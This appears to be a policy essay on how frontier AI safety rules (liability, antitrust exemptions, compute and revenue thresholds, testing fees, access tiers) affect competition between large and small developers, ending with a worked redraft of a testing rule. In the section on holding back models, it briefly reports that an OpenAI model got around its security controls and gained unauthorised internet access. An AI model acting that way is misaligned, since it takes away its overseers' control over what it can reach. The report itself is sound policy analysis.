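Anthropic itself delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this very substantial in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be almost half of a three-month lead. Accepting this setback is some evidence of the company's sincerity, though it could go on selling its existing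 models in the meantime.

A safety law is less likely to be one large developer's attempt to hold back another if both support it. OpenAI, for example, would be unlikely to back a law whose main effect was to keep it behind Anthropic. But both could gain from a law that kept a third company out, so a start-up can't infer much about its own prospects from their agreement.

Sacks would rely on product liability, under which people harmed by a product can sue its maker. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that the EU will extend strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, to standalone software from 9 December 2026. Liability is attractive to small firms because they don't have to file reports before they have caused harm.

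Liability is a weak deterrent against very large harms, however. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million, but a company with only $20 million to lose faces an expected loss of $200,000, and the victims bear the rest. A company worth hundreds of billions would have to pay in full, so liability alone would give it more reason to be careful than the smaller company has.

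In September, Sacks had objected to an approval process that would replace product liability. Amodei's November essay does not propose replacing it. In a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and supports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei writes that obeying a safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that liability is not enough by itself. Amodei also opposes using federal law to stop states from going further in most areas. These positions weaken the charge of capture, because a company that wanted a comfortable national standard would normally ask for protection from both lawsuits and stricter states. They do not help a small frontier developer, which might have to satisfy several states as well as Washington.

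### When a joint slowdown looks like a cartel

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to release new models every nine months instead of every six, customers would wait longer for better products, as they might if the companies had formed a cartel. If each generation of models costs a company $4 billion to develop, the slower schedule would also reduce its annual spending from $8 billion to $5.3 billion. An outsider could not easily tell whether the companies had agreed for the sake of safety or to save money.

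The case for allowing such agreements is that a company may be unable to slow down alone. Suppose two developers each value the current race at 5 and a joint slowdown at 6, counting both profit and the risk of disaster. If only one slows down, it loses customers and gets 2, while the other gets 8. Both would prefer the joint slowdown, but neither will slow down unless it can rely on the other to do the same.

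Constantin reports that Sacks told the companies in September that they could slow down whenever they liked, but should stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". Sacks also wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for the companies to agree not to build it. Sacks overlooks that antitrust law restricts such agreements between competitors. Each company could slow down on its own, as Anthropic did with its training delay, but would then lose ground to its competitors.

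*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". There is good reason to be suspicious of a broad exemption, because companies that can discuss when to release models can easily move on to discussing prices, and the government would find it harder to stop them. Much safety work doesn't need an exemption. Developers can tell each other about a dangerous fault, or publish their testing methods, without promising to sell less or develop more slowly.

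Government encouragement doesn't necessarily make an agreement legal. In 1940 the US Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had jointly propped up petrol prices and claimed that federal officials had known and approved. The Court held that the officials' approval gave the companies no immunity, because Congress had not authorised it. If the AI companies used the voluntary accord they signed at the White House in September 2026 to agree on release dates, a court might treat that agreement the same way.

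A law that imposes the same wait on everyone avoids most of this difficulty, because companies obeying Congress wouldn't need an agreement with each other or permission to make one. Amodei's November proposals take this approach, which makes them easier to defend than a private pact. But they are also more dangerous to a challenger if the wait is badly designed, because a law would bind outsiders too, who would remain free to overtake three leaders that made a private pact.

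### Holding back the strongest models

Safety rules could also help competitors by keeping the leaders' best models off the market. Open-weight developers lag the leaders by four months, and they would close about a third of that gap if they kept up their pace while the leaders released nothing new for six weeks. Leaders earn much of their money from having the best model, so even a short delay could cost them more than years of compliance reports.

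Developers may already be slowing down without a legal duty to do so. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. According to Lotz, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of them got around its security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

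A company can withhold a model from customers and still use it. Suppose a regulator blocks the leader's new model from sale for six months, and the model makes the leader's own research 1.5 times as fast. The leader completes nine months of ordinary research in that time. Its competitors appear to catch up, because they can compare themselves only with the leader's older product. Then the leader releases something three months further ahead than it would have been without the model. The leader loses revenue while it waits, but a company that can finance a $1 billion training run can probably survive six months without that revenue.

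A rule on release alone could therefore increase the leader's technical advantage. Amodei's waiting period and the power to block internal use would limit this, so they matter more to competition than the risk reports do. Both are also harder to enforce, because a regulator can see a public release but needs someone inside the company to find out which models its researchers are using.

Delaying the leading developer helps its competitors only until the same rule applies to them. A competitor four months behind will soon have a model with the same dangerous abilities and need the same safeguards. If the government lifts the restriction for everyone on the same day, for instance once a defence against a new kind of cyberattack is ready, the leader loses its four-month lead. But if each company must prove that its own safeguards work, the one with more safety researchers and more computing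 power for tests is more likely to be cleared first.

If developers had to prove a model was safe before releasing it, open-weight developers would find this hardest, because their safeguards have to survive users who can alter the model. They could match the leading companies on every ability that regulators consider safe to publish, but be unable to release more capable models. Small firms could still adapt free models for ordinary work, but would have to buy access to the most capable ones from approved companies.

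## Ways to design safety rules that do not favour the largest firms

Safety rules cannot avoid doing some harm to small developers, who lose access, for example, to free models that are too dangerous to publish. But much of the harm comes from details that have little to do with danger, such as how abruptly requirements increase at a threshold or who pays for a test. Legislators can change these details, though doing so usually takes some public money or reduces safety somewhat.

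### Who has to comply

The GDPR applied most of its duties to firms of every size, while Britain's open banking order gave the most expensive work to the nine largest banks. AI laws so far sort developers mainly by training compute and revenue. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists other possible criteria, including a model's development cost, its score on tests of dangerous skills and its number of commercial users. A cost threshold would limit the rules to models that take a lot of capital to develop, and the report links this to concern about barriers to competition.

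Compute thresholds help small firms because they exempt training runs below the threshold, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out. But training compute is a poor guide to danger. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) gives the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that could outperform many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Models of this type also do better when they get more computing time to answer a question, which a training threshold doesn't count. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites research on four ways to reach frontier capabilities while staying below the threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model, but still describes compute thresholds as useful for a first screen.

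Even training compute is hard to measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computing used to generate synthetic training data, or the work repeated after a run crashes. A company with enough lawyers can choose the answers that keep it below the threshold, and regulators then have to audit its training to check the total.

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies instead of models. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development last year, or plans to this year. The threshold limits the burden relative to spending, since a compliance bill of $20 million is at most 2 per cent of such a budget. It also covers a laboratory that has raised billions but sells nothing, which a revenue test would miss.

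A company could try to evade the rule by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law can already treat related companies as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that such a split would be noticed. That seems right for subsidiaries, but a partner that a developer funds without controlling would be a harder case. A company close to the spending threshold might also cut its safety research to stay below it. Legislators could exclude safety research from the total, but developers would then have a reason to label more of their work as safety research.

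Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) combines the approaches. It would cover a developer only if its models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train and it either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion on research and development. In October, David Sacks attacked a bill he said Anthropic had written, because its threshold of 10²⁵ operations would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). That would be a serious fault if compute were the only test, since a training run of that size can cost about $14 million. But the framework also has the revenue or spending test, so a start-up would have to become a large company before the rules applied to it.

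### Softening the edge of a threshold

A sharp threshold gives a growing company a reason to stop just below it. Take a rule that costs $20 million a year and applies to every developer with revenue above $500 million. A developer that keeps 20 cents of each dollar as profit earns $100 million at the threshold and only about $80 million just above it. If T is the threshold, F the cost of the rule and m the profit on each dollar, the developer gets back to where it was only when its revenue reaches

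T + F / m

which is $600 million here. A developer that expects to end up anywhere between $500 million and $600 million would do better to turn customers away. The table compares this rule with one whose cost rises steadily from zero at $500 million to $20 million at $1 billion.

| Revenue | Profit with no rule | Profit with a sharp threshold | Profit with a phased cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
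| $510 million | $102 million | $82 million | $101.6 million |
| $600 million | $120 million | $100 million | $116 million |
| $1 billion | $200 million | $180 million | $180 million |

With the phased cost, the developer always gains by growing. A fee can rise this smoothly, but an audit cannot be phased in gradually, and most duties are like audits in this respect, so they have to be introduced in steps. If four duties cost $5 million each and start at different levels of revenue, a developer would give up at most $25 million of revenue to avoid the next one, instead of the $100 million it would give up if all four started at the same level.

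Legislators can also phase in duties. If a developer's revenue grows by 50 per cent a year, it would rise from $500 million to $1.125 billion during a two-year grace period, and the $20 million compliance cost would fall from 4 per cent of revenue to 1.8 per cent. However, two years is a long time to leave a powerful model untested, so a grace period is easier to justify for governance reports than for tests of whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

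Compute thresholds have the same sharp cutoff. A developer can stop training just short of 10²⁵ operations and spend the money it saves on more computing time for each answer. The model may be nearly as capable, but it escapes the regulator's oversight. California's law has applied only since January 2026, so it is too early to say how many developers will stay below its thresholds.

### Who pays for testing

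If two developers must each buy a safety test that costs $10 million, the test is a fixed cost that puts the smaller developer at a disadvantage. A fee in proportion to revenue raises the same $20 million without that disadvantage.

| | Developer with revenue of $30 billion | Developer with revenue of $600 million |
|---|---|---|
| Each buys its own test | $10 million (0.03%) | $10 million (1.7%) |
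| Fee in proportion to revenue | $19.6 million (0.07%) | $0.4 million (0.07%) |
| Publicly funded test | Nothing | Nothing |

The proportional fee creates a different problem, because the testers get 98 per cent of their money from one company. They could become as reluctant to upset it as a publisher that depends on Google's payments. The government should therefore fix the rate in law and collect the fee like a tax, so that the company cannot threaten to withhold it.

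Anthropic suggests funding evaluators through the government or a common industry fund. It also suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, so that no company can choose a lenient one. Random assignment could help small developers too, because an evaluator that depends on repeat business from OpenAI has a reason to serve OpenAI first.

A public agency could do the testing without charging developers. Taxpayers would then pay to test the products of companies that earn billions, and a cut in the agency's budget would delay every developer. The delay would do the most harm to a start-up with six months of cash left.

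Shared tools reduce the total cost as well as changing who pays it. If 20 developers each spend $3 million on building a set of tests, they spend $60 million. If an agency builds one set for $3 million and each developer spends $100,000 on running it, the total is $5 million. The common interface in British open banking saved start-ups money in a similar way. But developers that use the same tests will miss the same problems, and they can train a model to pass tests they have seen. Keeping some of the questions secret helps, but this makes the tests less useful to a developer that wants to check its model in advance.

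### Who sets the terms

Under Australia's 2021 code, the platforms chose which publishers to pay. In Europe, Google designed a privacy filter that removed most of the search data it had to share, and the Commission later replaced the filter. A frontier developer would have similar power if it could choose which outside researchers examine its models, or write the tests that its competitors have to pass.

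*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reports that the six signatories of the White House accord of September 2026 (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) will meet regularly to set safety standards, and that the accord's text says it may make sense to turn its steps into law later. These companies know a great deal about frontier models and should help write the standards. But if their standards became law, start-ups that had no part in the meetings would have to comply too.

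An open committee would publish its drafts and pay for small firms and independent researchers to take part. It would also be slower, so in an emergency an agency could issue temporary standards that would expire unless the committee confirmed them.

An independent agency also has to publish its criteria and apply them consistently. Anthropic proposes that models with equivalent capabilities should meet the same standards and that developers should be able to challenge decisions quickly in court. These measures would make it harder for a government to block a trailing developer's model after allowing a similar one from the leading developer.

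Proposals often leave thresholds and assessment arrangements until last. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), reviewers found that OpenAI's plan for federal rules set out the pre-emption of state laws far more fully than its threshold definitions or the institutions that would assess models. A start-up cannot tell what such a law would cost until it knows the threshold and who will assess its models.

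The compute threshold will also need to change over time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that better algorithms will make any fixed threshold out of date, so regulators need the power to revise it quickly. Anthropic wants a review every year.

A fixed threshold for training compute can miss dangerous models while also catching more ordinary ones. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations and a dangerous ability takes that much computing today. If better algorithms cut the requirement by two thirds each year, a model with that ability will need only about 10²⁵ operations in two years, well below the threshold. If the price of computing also halves over that time, a run of 10²⁶ operations will cost about $70 million instead of $139 million, so more start-ups will cross the threshold with models that may be quite ordinary. Lowering the threshold would catch the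 dangerous model but also many more start-ups. Whoever reviews the rule therefore needs the power to change the kind of test as well as the number.

If a rule expired automatically when its review was missed, opponents could end it just by delaying the review. Keeping the rule in force until somebody revises it is safer, but an outdated burden on small firms could then last for years.

### Access on fair terms

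Some models are too dangerous to sell to everyone but useful to, say, a small company that defends hospitals against cyberattacks. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that current frameworks set out what developers should do as capabilities rise but give little guidance on who may use those capabilities. It proposes tiers of access based on the thresholds and evaluations those frameworks already use.

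A proportionate test would require stronger security for more dangerous models. It would check how the hospital company stores data, logs its use of the model and vets its staff. It would not depend on whether the company had raised €50 million, as the test for some young search companies does, or could set aside cash like an American broadband provider.

Every extra recipient still adds some risk. If each has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking the model in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is 5 per cent with 10 recipients and 39 per cent with 100. If recipients used the model inside a secure facility that cut each one's risk to 0.05 per cent, 100 of them would pose about the same total risk as 10 without it. A small firm could rent space there instead of building its own facility. The frontier developer should not be the only host, because it would then control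 both the supply of the model and its customers' access to it.

If a government gives one developer secret data for testing biological risks, it should offer the data on the same terms to any other developer that meets the security requirements. Otherwise, only the first developer could prove that its model was safe.

### When a duty to open a model backfires

Another way to help small firms is to require large developers to open their models. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, which first appeared in October 2025, contains a mathematical model in which such a requirement can lower welfare, meaning the combined gains of consumers and companies.

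An incumbent sells access to its AI model to a firm that adapts it into a product. Greater openness, written η, gives the firm more tools and information, so it can adapt the model more cheaply. To reach quality Q₁ in the first period, it pays

c × Q₁² / (1 + η)

An entrant offers a second AI model in the next period. Whatever the incumbent published also makes the entrant's model cheaper to adapt, while the firm's experience makes it cheaper to stay with the incumbent. If k measures how much the firm learns from use, and the two developers then offer equal terms, it stays if

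k × Q₁ ≥ η

The incumbent can give up on keeping the customer, charge a high fee and open the model fully. It can keep the customer by charging the high fee and restricting openness. Or it can charge a low fee, which encourages the customer to use the model heavily and gain experience.

If a law requires full openness, the incumbent cannot retain the customer within the range the analysis covers, so it has no reason to charge a low fee. The table works out the equations using the paper's illustrative numbers, with openness from 0 to 1.5 and a fee of either 0.5 or 2.5.

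| Strength of learning (k) | Incumbent's choice without the law | Welfare without the law | Welfare with the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | High fee, openness 1.50 | 154.2 | 154.2 |
| 0.20 | High fee, openness 0.33 | 56.4 | 154.2 |
| 0.25 | Low fee, openness 1.29 | 145.4 | 154.2 |
| 0.26 | Low fee, openness 1.41 | 158.7 | 154.2 |

In the last row, the law adds little openness but raises the fee fivefold. The customer adapts the model less, and first-period welfare falls from 29.6 to 16.6. In the second period, the entrant's model is cheaper to adapt and welfare rises from 129.1 to 137.5, but this gain is smaller than the first-period loss.

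The law lowers welfare only if the incumbent would otherwise have charged a low fee and learning is strong enough. With these numbers, k has to be above about 0.257, and the analysis stops at 0.267, so the loss occurs in only about 4 per cent of the range. The gain at k = 0.20, by contrast, is very large. The loss can also disappear if the customer's experience is partly useful with the entrant's model.

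Even where the law lowers welfare, it does not entrench the incumbent, because the customer moves to the entrant. The calculation leaves out compliance costs and any safety benefit. It also concerns published material that helps people adapt a model. A confidential incident report to a regulator does not help competitors in this way, so the result is a poor argument against safety reporting.

### Dangerous models from small developers

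An exemption for small developers makes sense only if their models are less dangerous, and that is becoming harder to assume. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given capability. Developers can also get comparable abilities for much less by training a model on a stronger model's answers.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that company-based rules may not be adequate if dangerous capabilities spread widely, and that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. They would still regulate the largest developers, and would spend heavily on protecting critical infrastructure from misuse of AI. That spending would put no burden on small developers.

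Legislators can narrow the gap by exempting small firms from reports and fees without exempting their models from tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests using several thresholds, one for general capability and others for specific risks. The biological threshold would then cover a small developer of a powerful biology model, whatever its revenue.

How thoroughly to test small developers' models depends on the harm the models could do. Suppose 200 small developers each release a model, and two of the models are dangerous. Fully testing every model at $3 million each would cost $600 million. Screening them all automatically at $20,000 each, then fully testing ten of them, would cost $34 million. But if the screen has a one in five chance of missing each dangerous model, it will miss 0.4 of them on average. Fully testing every model costs $566 million more, so if full tests catch every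 dangerous model, the extra spending is worthwhile when a missed model does more than about $1.4 billion of damage on average.

Some of the harms that safety laws address are far larger than that. For those harms, requiring the full test of every developer may be justified, but the test would need public funding for small developers to survive.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that a rule triggered by dangerous abilities gives developers a reason not to look for them. Compulsory outside screening removes most of that temptation, though a developer can still avoid it by training a model in secret.

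Open-weight models need to be screened before release, and the testers have to try removing the safeguards. If a model fails the screening, large developers that sell access to theirs will still gain customers, however well the rule is drafted.

### Whether more competitors make AI safer

If competition makes AI more dangerous, helping entrants could be a mistake even when it costs nothing. Gan makes this case with a mathematical model of identical AI laboratories that decide how much of their computing power to use to make models more capable. Slowing down gives safety research time to catch up, but a laboratory that does so may lose the commercial lead. Each laboratory also considers only its own share of the danger its speed creates.

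Gan measures danger as hazard, the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period of development. A laboratory accepts another month's delay only if this reduces hazard by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × Π / (Π + N × B)

where N is the number of laboratories, r the monthly discount rate and κ the advantage of arriving early. Π is the value of winning the race and B what each laboratory is worth even if it loses. The required reduction rises with N.

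| Laboratories | Hazard reduction needed to accept a month's delay | Computing spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 81% |

These percentages depend on Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three laboratories would use half their computing for capability. Gan also holds safety spending fixed, so laboratories in the model cannot compete by being safer.

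In Gan's model, common rules reduce the risk of catastrophe more than having fewer competitors does. Going from three laboratories to two reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53 per cent, while keeping all three and binding them to the pace that maximises their joint payoff reduces it to 6 per cent. The race also disappears if every laboratory publishes its capability findings at once, because nobody can get ahead, though foreign rivals would get the findings too.

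The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a theoretical study of two firms, finds that racing at full speed is an equilibrium when the hazard is low. Reducing an industry to two companies therefore may not stop a race.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, and found that falling behind led to unsafe choices. If companies behave similarly, a safety rule that puts a small developer further behind could make it more reckless. But companies have boards and regulators, so pairs of people in an experiment are only a rough guide to how companies behave.

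*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that competition can encourage safety. In Tsoy's mathematical model, several firms, such as travel agencies, build products on one provider's AI model and pay for the accidents their products cause. A firm that invests in safety has fewer accidents and lower costs, so it can win customers from the others. The firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may invest too little, because it receives only part of the benefit. The results cover everyday errors, such as a chatbot's bad legal advice, but not catastrophic risks.

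Having several suppliers also protects customers from a fault in one of them. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) compares dependence on a few models to a monoculture, in which one failure affects everyone at once. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together have 80 per cent of the market, so a flaw in one company's model could spread quickly to every application built on it. But each provider has several families of models, and most application developers keep a backup with another provider.

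Much of the disagreement comes from the kind of harm each side has in mind. If one provider serves everybody and has a 5 per cent chance of a serious failure in a year, there is a 5 per cent chance that everyone loses service at once. If ten equal providers each have that same 5 per cent chance, the chance that at least one fails is 40 per cent, but usually only a tenth of customers suffer. Having ten providers is therefore better when the harm is lost service, but far worse when a single failure could start a pandemic.

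*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe. The evidence favours easy entry for firms that adapt models, whose harms fall mostly on customers who can switch to another provider. At the frontier, it favours limits that apply to every developer over limits on the number of developers.

### A testing rule, drafted twice

Here is an invented rule with several of the faults described above:

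"Before releasing a general-purpose model, or any modified version of one, a developer shall buy a safety certificate from an evaluator on the Industry Committee's list."

The five largest developers make up the committee. Each model or modified version that a developer releases needs a certificate, which costs $3 million, and every developer must also publish an annual safety report, which costs $2 million to prepare. A developer with four releases a year therefore pays $14 million, whatever its size. A legislator might exempt small developers to spare them this cost, but then nobody would test their models.

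The redrafted rule keeps small developers' models under supervision but changes who does the work and who pays:

"Before releasing a general-purpose model, or any modified version of one, a developer must submit it to the Agency's free screen. If the screen finds signs of a dangerous capability, the Agency must choose an evaluator at random, pay for a full test and decide within 30 days."

Developers with revenue above $500 million pay for the testing through a levy of 0.1 per cent on revenue above that line. The annual report becomes compulsory in stages as revenue rises from $500 million to $1 billion. The Agency publishes its criteria and reviews them every year through a committee that includes small developers and independent researchers. Each screen costs the developer $20,000 in staff time, and each full test costs another $300,000.

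| Cost of four releases a year | Large developer, revenue $30 billion | Small developer, revenue $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | $14 million (0.05%) | $14 million (28%) |
| Redraft, no full tests | $31.6 million (0.11%) | $80,000 (0.2%) |
| Redraft, four full tests | $32.8 million (0.11%) | $1.3 million (2.6%) |

The large developer's levy comes to $29.5 million. Four full tests of its own models would use $12 million of that, leaving $17.5 million for the screens and for testing other developers' models.

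The large developer pays more than twice as much under the redraft, so it may well prefer the first version and argue that fully testing every release is safer. It would have a point, because the screen will miss some dangerous models. The Agency could make the screen more sensitive, but each additional full test would cost the fund $3 million and a small developer $300,000, and would delay the small developer's release by up to 30 days.
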